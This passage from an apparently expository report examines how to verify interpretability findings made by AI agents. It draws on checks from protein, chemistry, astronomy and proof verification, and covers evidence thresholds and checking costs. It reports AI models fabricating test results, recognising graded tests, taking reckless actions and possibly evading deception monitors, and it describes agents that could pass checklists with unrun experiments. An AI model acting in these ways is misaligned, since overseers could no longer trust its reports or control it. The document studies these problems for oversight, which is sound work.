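In the earlier example, the check passed 62% of findings, which gives (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. But people first have to label enough findings to estimate a and b. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with direct human audits for 56 pairs of models, with one model answering questions and the other judging the answers. Even under favorable assumptions, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. A judge may therefore be more useful for screening individual findings than for measuring an agent's error rate.

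### When certification should lapse

A certificate should record the agent's exact model, tools, prompts and settings, along with the kind of finding and the models studied. It should also give the audit's sample size, sampling method and number of errors. A change in the agent's model or tools, or in the type of task, should suspend the certificate until a new audit. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend publishing the error rate and repeating the audit whenever models change. They would move a kind of result from human to AI review when audits show that AI reviewers judge it at least as well as humans do, and move it back if a later audit shows otherwise.

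Random audits should continue in the meantime, because some changes go unannounced. If auditors check 2% of findings, they will miss about 49 wrong ones on average before they catch the first. This average doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, although a worse agent will reach it sooner. Anyone who can't tolerate that many errors needs more frequent audits or has to verify each finding.

Current agents are far from certifiable for claims about what components do. In the HyVE study, the best agent on Llama-3-8B explained 8 of 10 components correctly, and an agent that is wrong a fifth of the time would almost never pass 60 checks without an error. Khan and colleagues recommend that nobody accept a plausible explanation until it has passed a causal test, and that failed or incomplete experiments remain visible to human reviewers. This matters for HyVE because, if it runs out of attempts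 without confirming any hypothesis, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, which a reader could easily mistake for a tested finding.

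## How other sciences check discoveries made by machines

Machines were producing findings faster than people could check them in biology, chemistry, astronomy and mathematics before this happened in interpretability. Each field had to develop its own checks, and in one well-known case the checks were too weak.

### Protein structure and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades, biologists tried to compute the shape from the sequence. A program may match known shapes only because its developers tuned it on them, so a contest called CASP tests programs on shapes that nobody has published.

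*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of these methods held every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine or haven't yet released. Entrants receive the sequences and have three weeks to submit predictions, or 72 hours if they are automatic servers. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratories' structures, and the organizers publish all the predictions.

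In the 2020 round, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a predicted backbone matches the real one. A score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. The organizers expected scores to reach at most about 90, because laboratory structures also contain errors. The best predictions scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and nearly all of these predictions came from DeepMind's AlphaFold2. Other groups beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

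The contest's organizers concluded that AlphaFold2 had solved the classical protein-folding problem, at least for single proteins. The contest's design made this conclusion hard to dispute. The structures were unpublished, so AlphaFold2 couldn't have memorized them, DeepMind didn't grade its own work, and 13 earlier rounds had shown how hard the test was. On the most difficult targets, the best scores rose from about 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020.

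Scores this high also raised doubts about the laboratory structures used as the answer key. For one protein, the best predictions fit the raw measurements better than the official structure did. An assessor examined 105 amino acids, in seven proteins, where the best predictions disagreed with the laboratory structures. Of these, 64 were close to a neighboring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. Assessors of interpretability agents should be as willing to return to the raw data when an agent contradicts a doubtful published label, such as the one for head 2.6.

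Organizers could run a similar contest for interpretability agents by training new models for each round, but they would have to change the order of events. CASP entrants can't easily determine a protein's structure in a laboratory within three weeks, whereas anyone who has a network can run an intervention on it in seconds. If the organizers announced the interventions first, entrants could run them and see the results. Entrants should therefore submit their explanations before the organizers choose the interventions. A separate predictor would then use each explanation to predict the results.

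Even then, the contest would measure less than CASP does. A laboratory can determine a protein's shape, so CASP can compare a predicted shape directly with the measured one. For head 9.9, researchers can measure only the effects that an explanation predicts, not the correct explanation itself.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic compounds automatically. Robots mix and heat powders, then take an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product. Software uses the pattern to identify the product and decide whether to change the recipe. According to Chemistry World (2024), the lab's creators reported in November 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The lab later made two more with human help.

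Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon raised doubts and began working with Leslie Schoop of Princeton. Their critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reports that seven of the 43 products contained less than 50% of the target compound by weight. Of the 36 that the A-Lab team classified as full successes, 35 had at least one of four errors.

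| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials.

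The most common error concerned the arrangement of atoms. Two metals in a crystal can occupy separate positions in a regular order, or share the same positions at random. The database that supplied the targets contained only ordered arrangements. For one target, Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted order should have produced an extra X-ray peak at about 21°, but none appeared. The X-ray pattern instead fit a blend of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. Five other products were related to the pigment Naples yellow. In three of these, the metals scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered versions give almost the same pattern.

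The critique blames a habit of looking only for evidence that the target is present. It argues that anyone who claims a new material should also test for every known material that could realistically have formed instead. An interpretability agent that reports a new kind of attention head should likewise test whether the head is a familiar kind, such as a previous-token head. Chemists can search a database of about 200,000 known structures for alternatives, but interpretability has no comparable catalog.

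Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied with more data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. He also wrote that a human could certainly analyze the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This second point is a fair defense of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new. The critics' analysis had limits too, because they had to recover the data from published graphs and didn't consider their alternative fits definitive.

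*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later correction changed the count to 36 compounds from 57 targets and left four results inconclusive. That is still far from the critics' count of zero. Xu and colleagues call for independent measurements to confirm such results.

The lab has since changed how it identifies its products. In *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of its reactions, human experts confirmed or rejected the software's proposals and redid the analysis where they disagreed. Fei (2026) describes the same arrangement in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*. One reason to keep people involved is that the standard score for how well a structure fits a pattern can be good for a wrong structure and bad for a correct one, as *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them*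 (2026) points out. Experts therefore also look at the plotted pattern. Faithfulness scores for circuits have a similar weakness, so a specialist from outside the team should see the results for individual sentences as well as the average.

### Planted signals in astronomy and physics

Astronomers often can't find out whether a faint signal was real, so they test their methods on signals they have planted themselves. NASA's Kepler telescope searched for planets by recording the slight dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it. Instrument noise and pairs of stars can cause similar dips. A program called the Robovetter sorted the dips into planet candidates and false alarms, producing Kepler's final catalog of 4,034 candidates without human sorting. Because the sorting was automated, astronomers could run the Robovetter on as much artificial data as they wanted, which let them try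 to measure the catalog's error rates for the first time (Christiansen, 2020).

According to NASA's documentation, astronomers added simulated dips to real data to measure how many planets the Robovetter missed. To measure false alarms, they turned the brightness records upside down or scrambled their order in time. Either change should remove the signals of real planets but preserve the general character of the noise, so almost anything the Robovetter accepts is a mistake. These records served the same purpose as the dead salmon in the brain scanner, but there were enough of them to measure a rate.

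Let E be the share of false signals that the program rejects in the altered data. If it rejects R signals in the real data and accepts A, then

share of accepted signals that are false ≈ R × (1 − E) / (E × A)

Suppose a program catches 99% of false positives, and on real data it rejects 990 signals and accepts 30. About 10 of those 30 will be false. Mullally (2020) reports that Kepler had this problem. Its vetting program, the Robovetter, caught 99% of false positives, but the catalog was still unreliable where there were few candidates. For orbits of 200 to 500 days, keeping only high-scoring candidates would produce a list that was 90% reliable but included only 35% of the planets.

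An evaluator could use the same method to test an agent that labels features. The evaluator would take real features, shuffle each one's activations among the passages, and let the agent either propose a label or report that there is no pattern. Any label for a shuffled feature is a false alarm, so these results give E. The agent's results on the unshuffled features give R and A. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct label for any real feature.

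The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistic the artificial data are. Mullally warns that the altered Kepler records didn't reproduce every kind of false alarm. Shuffled features would also miss a common error, in which a feature does follow a pattern but the agent describes it too narrowly.

Physicists have used planted signals to test people as well as software. The LIGO and Virgo detectors search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In a 2007 plan, *Blind Injection*, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration proposed adding fake signals with random properties at random times to test the search and rehearse the steps that lead to announcing a discovery.

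An entry in the detectors' public archive, GWOSC's *blind_injection*, dates one such fake to September 16, 2010. It imitated a neutron star spiraling into a black hole, and the analysts nicknamed it "Big Dog". In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, members of the team recall spending six months on the data, which passed every test. The collaboration approved a paper announcing the discovery. Only then did its managers reveal the secret, according to the statement reproduced by Fairhurst, in *The Big Dog “GW event”!*

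The team found the planted signal, so the test succeeded. But a single fake signal can't measure an error rate, and the search methods didn't all agree. Hayama (2011) reports that, based on a search designed for colliding objects, noise would produce such a signal an estimated once in 7,000 years. A more general search gave a rate of about once in three years, too high for the signal to count as a detection. The fake signal also contained an error, because outdated software had reversed it in one of the data streams.

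A technical document from LIGO adds that the test was blind only by convention, since any member willing to break the rules could find evidence of the fake. An interpretability agent might also look for such evidence, so evaluators should keep their records of planted mechanisms where no agent can read them. The records should also be complete. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in 2015, the team immediately had to check that nobody had injected it by accident.

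### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians have the most reliable check. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, far too long for ordinary peer review.

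Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
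4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written separately, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker went through all 175,187 modules of the proof in under 28 minutes.

Checking an argument this way is easy because a program only has to test whether each step follows the rules. This takes no insight, and nobody has to trust the argument's author. Software checked the 17 million lines, so people only had to judge whether one short statement was right.

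Proof checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found several in Lean's checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its correctness. Checkers written separately are less likely to share a bug than AI reviewers trained on the same text are to share a misconception.

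Some mathematicians already treat this check as a condition for publication. When OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, it had written the results in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related questions, released three checked results but held back another because Lean hadn't finished verifying it (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

Most claims about neural networks can't go through this process, because nobody has stated them precisely enough. Before a program could verify that head 9.9 is a name mover, somebody would have to define mathematically what counts as a name, what counts as copying it, and which sentences the claim covers. Experts had to vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis only once, but every interpretability finding would need its own statement, and researchers would then argue about whether the definitions captured the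 original claim.

Even a precise claim about a network can be hard to prove. Mathematicians choose definitions they can reason about, but a network's weights come from training and may follow no simple rule. So a verifier may have to work through enormous ranges of possible activations, which is why Hadad and colleagues could do this only for small networks.

A valid proof also doesn't have to be understandable. Torres points out that the checks established the Riemann hypothesis without explaining the proof. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem. But an interpretability finding is supposed to explain something, so a certificate that nobody understands would be much less useful.

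### What interpretability can borrow

Interpretability researchers could use existing technology to plant signals and to hide answers until agents submit their explanations. They could also invite specialists from outside the team to review important findings. Critics could check the A-Lab's conclusions because the lab had also published its X-ray patterns, which is another reason for agents to keep full records.

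An outside reviewer who doubts a claim about GPT-2 small can download identical weights, remove attention head 9.9 and run the same sentence as often as they like. Other scientists lack this advantage. A chemist who doubts a result may have to make the compound again, and an astronomer can't remove a planet to see whether its star stops dimming.

They usually don't have an agreed correct description to compare the results with, and accurate predictions can't fully replace one. In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) gives the example of the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul-smelling places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved people's health, but the theory was wrong about the cause. Germ theory replaced it only when new evidence separated the smell from the microbes.

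Experiments on networks are easier to arrange, but someone still has to devise one that distinguishes between rival explanations. Researchers studying group composition in small networks could inspect and change every weight, yet they published two conflicting accounts of how the networks work.

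## Stricter evidence for higher-stakes decisions

Interpretability findings rarely come with proof, so people have to act on findings that may be false. How confident they should be in a finding before acting on it depends on the stakes.

If acting on a true finding gains B and acting on a false one loses L, acting is worthwhile when the finding's probability p is high enough:

p > L / (L + B)

If acting on a false finding would lose as much as acting on a true one would gain, the threshold for accepting a finding is a 50% chance that it is true. Suppose a finding has a 70% chance of being true. A researcher choosing the next experiment might gain nine times as much from a true finding as they would lose from a false one, so the threshold is 10% and the finding is good enough. A company deciding whether to release a model might lose 99 times as much from a false finding as it would gain from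 a true one, so the threshold is 99% and the same finding falls far short.

The formula also shows how much more evidence a higher threshold requires. Suppose a finding is initially as likely to be true as false, and each check passes 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones. Passing one check raises the probability to 82%, two to 95%, three to 98.9% and four to 99.8%. A finding must therefore pass four checks to clear the 99% threshold, even if the checks' errors are independent.

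Nobody can estimate the loss L and the gain B precisely for a release decision. If the loss is 50 times the gain, the threshold is 98%, and if it is 200 times, the threshold is 99.5%. Few interpretability tests are precise enough to distinguish these probabilities. When the threshold is this high, the formula is mainly a reason to require several different kinds of evidence.

### One feature, four uses

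Developers already find features with alarming labels. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion." Suppose an agent reports a feature that is active when a model deceives someone. The stakes in this table are hypothetical, and each use of the finding also requires the tests in the rows above it.

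| Use | Loss compared with gain | Probability needed | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | One-ninth | 10% | A saved record and a quick try on new texts |
| Publishing the finding | 4 times | 80% | Rerun code, held-out texts and interventions, null models, correction for the number of features searched, replication |
| Monitoring conversations | 9 times | 90% | Rates of misses and false alarms on realistic conversations, comparison with a monitor that only reads the text |
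| Supporting a release | 99 times | 99% | Models with several kinds of planted deception, adversarial review, tests on the final model, replication by outsiders |

For exploration, the finding only has to be promising. A researcher can check in minutes whether the feature is more active on a few lies than on a few honest answers. Replicating the finding first would probably take longer than following a bad lead.

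Publication requires a more exact claim. A feature labeled "deception" might be active on any text *about* deception, such as a spy novel or an honest explanation of fraud. The held-out texts should include examples like these, along with honest mistakes, which are false but not deceptive. Authors need less evidence if they call the feature a candidate, because a wrong label then does less harm.

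In monitoring, even an accurate feature can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and the feature flags 90% of deceptive conversations and 1% of honest ones. In a million conversations, it will flag 90 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. Blocking every flagged conversation would be a mistake more than 99% of the time, but sending them all to a second, more careful check could be worthwhile.

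Anthropic uses internal activations this way to prevent cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, a probe screens all of Fable's traffic and passes anything that seems related to hacking to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model then answers instead, so a false alarm usually means only that the user gets a weaker answer. A milder action reduces L, so weaker evidence can be enough to justify it.

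A release decision often depends on a different claim, that the model isn't deceptive. The evidence is that the deception feature stayed inactive during testing, which is convincing only if the model can't deceive anyone without activating it. That could be false even if the feature's label is right, just as a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Testers therefore need to measure how often models deceive without activating the feature, using models that played no part in its discovery.

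### Grading the evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system for grading evidence in medicine. Reviewers take all the evidence about a treatment's effect on one outcome, such as survival, and rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, evidence from different patients or treatments than the ones in question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

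GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient would otherwise probably die, or only weakly recommend a well-tested treatment whose benefits barely outweigh its harms. The same separation would suit interpretability. One rating would describe how well the tests support the finding, and the people making each decision would set the minimum rating they require.

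Some of GRADE's reasons for downgrading evidence are easy to apply to interpretability. A finding about the model's behavior in artificial tests is indirect evidence about its behavior with real users, and abandoned hypotheses left out of the report are like unpublished studies. GRADE's starting levels of certainty are harder to adapt. An intervention resembles a randomized trial because the researcher controls the change, but it may put the model into a state that never occurs naturally.

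Lan and colleagues cite GRADE as a precedent in their June 2026 call for standards, which they wrote partly in response to the group-composition dispute. Their tables pair common errors with guidelines for auditors, but they don't offer a finished grading system. The guidelines include following a probe with an intervention, and repeating activation patching with several sets of prompts because the choice of prompts can change the result.

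They also illustrate how software might grade a circuit from A to E by its estimated minimality score. The cutoffs run from 0.95 down to 0.60, and they aren't tied to any decision. The score measures how nearly minimal a circuit is, not the probability that the claim is true, so it would be wrong to compare it directly with L / (L + B).

Their proposal for tracking sources is more useful for high-stakes decisions. Each claim would link to the plots, experiments and assumptions that support it. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following that claim. The system could also record the purpose for which someone accepted each finding. It could then warn a company if its case for releasing a model relied on a feature that a researcher had accepted only as a lead to investigate.

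Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit that shows why details matter. Researchers claim to have found the components a medical model uses to recognize descriptions of heart attacks. The auditors rerun the code, inspect the altered prompts, reproduce the main results on held-out cases, and find no problems. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent".

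Suppose patching a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and that of "not urgent" from 20% to 40%, while irrelevant words become less likely. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model still prefers "not urgent" by two to one. In the hypothetical audit, several components that had seemed important have little or no effect on this preference. The auditors therefore reject the study for clinical use until the researchers repeat it with a better measure. The study could still give another researcher a reasonable lead.

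### How a developer uses these findings

Before releasing a model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests. It also publishes risk reports. These resemble *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A Claude-based agent produced the interpretability findings in the September 2026 system card. Anthropic gave the agent transcripts and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The agent looked for places where the model's internal states differed from what the model had written. Claude sorted the results into patterns, and people reviewed them. Anthropic had used a similar process for Claude Opus 5.

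In one transcript, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its tests, although it could not run code in that conversation. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which Anthropic classed as awareness of fabrication. In other patterns, the model recognized that an action was wrong but described it as routine, or treated a conversation as a graded test without saying so.

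Anthropic concluded that the patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated a significant alignment problem. The evidence for this conclusion has several limits. All the activations came from an early version of the model, so the final version could differ. The investigator mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so the search could easily miss deception that the monitor had missed. Similarity to earlier models is reassuring only if those models were safe.

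The individual findings are also less certain than they sound. The transcript alone shows that the model invented its test results. The tool adds the claim that the model *knew* it had invented them, but Anthropic describes no intervention to confirm this. The findings are good leads, and human review makes them more credible, but they wouldn't meet the standard that the table above sets for a causal claim.

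Interpretability findings are only part of the case for releasing a model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. One of the report's four general claims was that an alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. That assessment combined interpretability with simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing. Anthropic says the alignment assessment provides somewhat weaker evidence for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less. It argues that this makes little difference because several other lines of evidence support the same claims.

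How good that defense is depends on how many of the findings must be true. If a release requires all five findings to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. If any one of them would be enough, the chance that all five are false is less than one in a million. But this second figure is far too low if the findings share a weakness, such as the model behaving better when it recognizes a test.

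Outsiders can check whether an argument supports its conclusion, but checking the underlying results is harder. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that another part of Anthropic's case, about AI speeding up AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Interpretability findings have the same problem, because only people with access to a model's internals can repeat the interventions. Anyone can test a claim about head 9.9, but only reviewers given access by Anthropic can test one about Claude's activations.

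Anthropic also had Claude review its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a copy of Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes searching internal messages and documents for anything the draft left out or misrepresented. It began by acknowledging its conflict of interest as a Claude model. Disclosing a conflict helps but doesn't remove it, so a review like this can supplement an independent review but not replace one.

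Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can deal with the failures that behavioral tests miss. That is a reason to use these findings as one part of a safety case, and to check whether the case would still be sound without them.

### Alarms and reassurance

A feature that is useful for detecting a problem can still be poor evidence that the problem is absent. Suppose 5% of models like the one under test have a hidden tendency to deceive, and a deception feature becomes active during testing in 70% of those models and in 5% of the others. If the feature becomes active, the probability that the model has the tendency rises from 5% to 42%, which is enough to justify an investigation. If it stays inactive, the developer can be 98.4% sure that the model lacks the tendency, up from 95% before the test but still short of a 99% threshold.

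To reach 99%, the feature would have to detect at least 82% of deceptive models. Testers can measure the detection rate on models with planted deception, but a model that deceives in some other way may not activate the feature at all.

Anthropic was similarly cautious about reassuring conclusions in its overall risk rating. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. It believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but raised it because it had become less certain.

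False alarms also do harm, which is a reason not to accept every alarm on weak evidence. If a developer monitors 30 features and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 79% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or spend so long investigating them that they miss a real problem. Delaying a safe model also deprives people of its benefits.

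A false alarm can even make a model less safe. Suppose the developer retrains the model until the suspected deception feature stays inactive. If the feature represented fiction about liars, the developer has damaged a harmless ability. If it tracked deception, the model may have learned to deceive without activating it, and the developer has lost a warning sign. In either case, the developer may wrongly conclude that it has fixed the problem.

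Each response to an alarm should have its own evidence threshold. Asking someone to read the transcript takes little effort, so a 5% chance of a real problem may be enough to justify it. Postponing a release should require more evidence, and retraining the model should require an intervention showing what the feature does. When an easy investigation could prevent serious harm, the formula gives a low threshold without any special rule for alarms.

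Sometimes a developer accepts an alarming finding and releases the model anyway. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses suggested it was aware of breaking rules. Anthropic may still have taken the finding seriously, since even a true finding may not justify withholding a model if the behavior is rare and other safeguards limit the harm. But the developer is then using the evidence for those safeguards as reassurance, so that evidence has to meet the stricter standard.

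### When a tier becomes a box to tick

Any system of tiers gives researchers a reason to do the minimum needed to pass. Lan and colleagues warn that completing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". They want guidelines to be few, open to revision and only one part of an assessment.

Their own example of an automated checklist shows how this could happen. A language model reads a short explanation of the indirect-object circuit and looks for evidence on ten points. The explanation passes eight. It fails the other two because it doesn't mention repeating the analysis with different random seeds, or trying alternatives when two components were equally good candidates for removal. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the model checks only the text of the explanation, so an agent could pass by adding two sentences about experiments it never ran.

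Adding up the passes would also hide the problem in the heart-attack study, which did almost everything right but made one error that invalidated its main claim. A tier should therefore list failures that block acceptance regardless of the other results, and require the auditor to explain how each test could have shown that this particular claim was false. At the higher tiers, the auditor should also choose at least one test that the agent doesn't know about in advance.

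Auditors can check whether a tier is strict enough by retesting a random sample of the findings accepted under it. If those findings are supposed to have at least a 90% chance of being true and only 70% of the sample holds up, the tier is too lenient. Leads and published findings are numerous enough for this check, but release decisions are too rare to measure an error rate near 1%.

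## What checking costs and when it cancels the speedup

Stricter standards take more human time, and past a certain point a person could do the research in less time than it takes to check an agent's version. A simple model gives a rough idea of where that point is. Suppose a person needs H hours to produce one true finding. An agent's finding takes r hours of human time to check, and a share q of the agent's findings are true and pass the check. For each finding that passes, the person has to check 1/q of them, which takes r/q hours. The gain from delegating is therefore

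gain = H / (r/q) = qH / r

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H | 40 hours | Assumed (one working week) |
| q | 0.3 | Assumed |
| r | 2.2 hours | Average measured by Bai and colleagues |

With these values, a person gets one good finding for every 7.3 hours of checking instead of every 40 hours of research, a speedup of about 5.5 times. Delegation stops saving time when r reaches qH, which is 12 hours.

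If r omits the time people spend helping agents, the estimated gain will be too high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If instructions and corrections add three hours per finding, the gain falls from 5.5 to 2.3.

Counting false acceptances as successes also inflates the gain. Suppose the check passes 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones. If 30 of 100 findings are true, 27 true findings and 14 false ones will pass. Someone who counts all 41 will calculate a gain of 7.5, when the real gain is 4.9 before subtracting any harm the false ones cause.

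People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an early-2025 study that METR (2026) describes, participants overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Anyone who uses this formula should measure H and r instead of guessing.

### Measured review times

Bai and colleagues timed the human experts who worked through MechEvalAgent's checklist.

| Research output | Human expert, average | MechEvalAgent, typical |
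|---|---|---|
| Agent's replication of a known result | 1.0 hours | Under 30 minutes |
| Agent's work on an open question | 2.3 hours | Under 30 minutes |
| Human-written project | 3.35 hours | About an hour |

A new finding is more like the open questions than the replications, so 2.3 hours is probably the best of these estimates for r, and it gives a gain of 5.2. The human-written projects took longest to review, partly because they had more code and partly because the experts had to work out the goals and methods from the paper. The agents had to supply a plan and a guide to their code, which suggests that good records save reviewers time.

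These times cover a whole research output, which may contain several findings. But they are too short for a thorough check, because the experts missed many failures that MechEvalAgent reported. A release decision might require several kinds of test, which could easily take more than 12 hours.

### Computing costs

Running an agent on a small circuit costs far less than checking its work. Khan and colleagues estimate that running HyVE on all 84 benchmark circuits cost $147.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($1.76 per circuit), $77.47 with GPT-5.4 ($0.92) and $33.81 with Gemini 3.1 Pro ($0.40). Qwen3-Coder ran on the researchers' own hardware and took about 10 GPU-hours. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, 2.2 hours of checking costs $220, which is 125 times the per-circuit cost with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

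Choosing the cheapest agent would therefore be a mistake if it is wrong more often. On the Llama-3-8B circuit, Claude explained eight of ten components correctly and Gemini explained one. If those rates held and each explanation took 2.2 hours to check, a person would spend 2.75 hours per correct explanation with Claude and 22 hours with Gemini.

Longer investigations are different. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes agents that spent 800 hours improving a training method, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models. To include computing in the formula, let c be its cost per finding and w the cost of an hour of human time:

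gain = qH / (r + c/w)

If each finding took 40 agent-hours at $22 an hour, computing would cost the same as 8.8 hours of human time, and the gain would fall from 5.5 to 1.1. Most interpretability experiments should need far less computing. The price of a given level of AI capability also falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, so human time will probably make up a growing share of the total cost.

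### What automatic screening gains and loses

Suppose an agent produces 100 findings, 30 of them true, and checking them all takes people 220 hours. If an automatic screen passes all 30 true findings and only 20 of the 70 false ones, people have 50 findings to check, 60% of them true, which takes 110 hours. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain to 10.9.

A less accurate screen might pass 21 true findings and 14 false ones. The share of true findings is still 60%, so the formula again gives 10.9, but the screen has rejected nine true findings. This hardly matters if the agent can easily produce more, but there may be no substitutes if the findings are about the parts of one circuit. Rediscovering the nine by hand would take 360 hours. Checking all 65 rejected findings would recover them, but would take 143 hours, which is all the time that screening saved.

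A finding is worth checking when its chance of being true is above r/H, where H is the number of hours it would otherwise take to produce a true finding. Here that threshold is 5.5%. The rejected findings have a 14% chance of being true, so they are worth checking too, and people should use a screen this inaccurate only to decide which findings to check first.

Evaluators need to know how often a screen rejects good work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers generally rejected two papers written by agents, and both papers deserved rejection. The study had no good paper for comparison, so it is unclear whether the reviewers were judging quality or would have rejected any paper.

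The rule for combining repeated reviews also affects how many sound items are rejected. Bai and colleagues passed an item only if MechEvalAgent passed it in all three runs. If each run fails a sound item 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, this rule rejects 27% of sound items, while a majority vote rejects about 3%. When Bai and colleagues switched to a majority vote, agreement with the human experts rose to 89.4%.

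### Which tests to run first

The table lists the main tests, roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Only the human review times are measured, and the others are estimates.

| Test | Human time | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the log for an intervention | Almost none | Causal claims with no causal test | A badly designed intervention |
| Rerun the code | Minutes | Missing files, numbers that don't match the report | A mistake in the design |
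| Try fresh inputs, control heads and null models | Minutes, once set up | Explanations that fit only the original data, effects that any head would have | Rival explanations that make the same predictions |
| Have another agent review and run the work | Minutes to read its report | Departures from the plan, wrong metrics | Errors that both agents tend to make |
| Human review | 1 to 3.35 hours | Misread numbers, overly broad claims | Small errors in long code |
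| Independent human replication | Days | Flaws in the original code, tools or design | Assumptions that both teams share |

In Khan and colleagues' study, even the first test, an automatic search of the logs, could have flagged the 16 circuits that Claude Code explained without a causal intervention, before anyone read the explanations.

The order of the tests matters because each one reduces the number of findings that reach the next. Suppose a careful human replication takes 20 hours and is always right. Replicating all 100 findings would take 2,000 hours and confirm 30, or about 67 hours per confirmed finding, so it would be quicker for people to do the research themselves.

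Now suppose quick tests first remove 50 false findings. Human review of the remaining 50 takes 110 hours and passes 27 true findings and 4 false ones, and replicating those 31 takes 620 hours. The total is 730 hours for 27 confirmed findings, or 27 hours each. This is a speedup of about 1.5 times, whereas delegation under the same standard would save no time without the quick tests. The process also loses three true findings.

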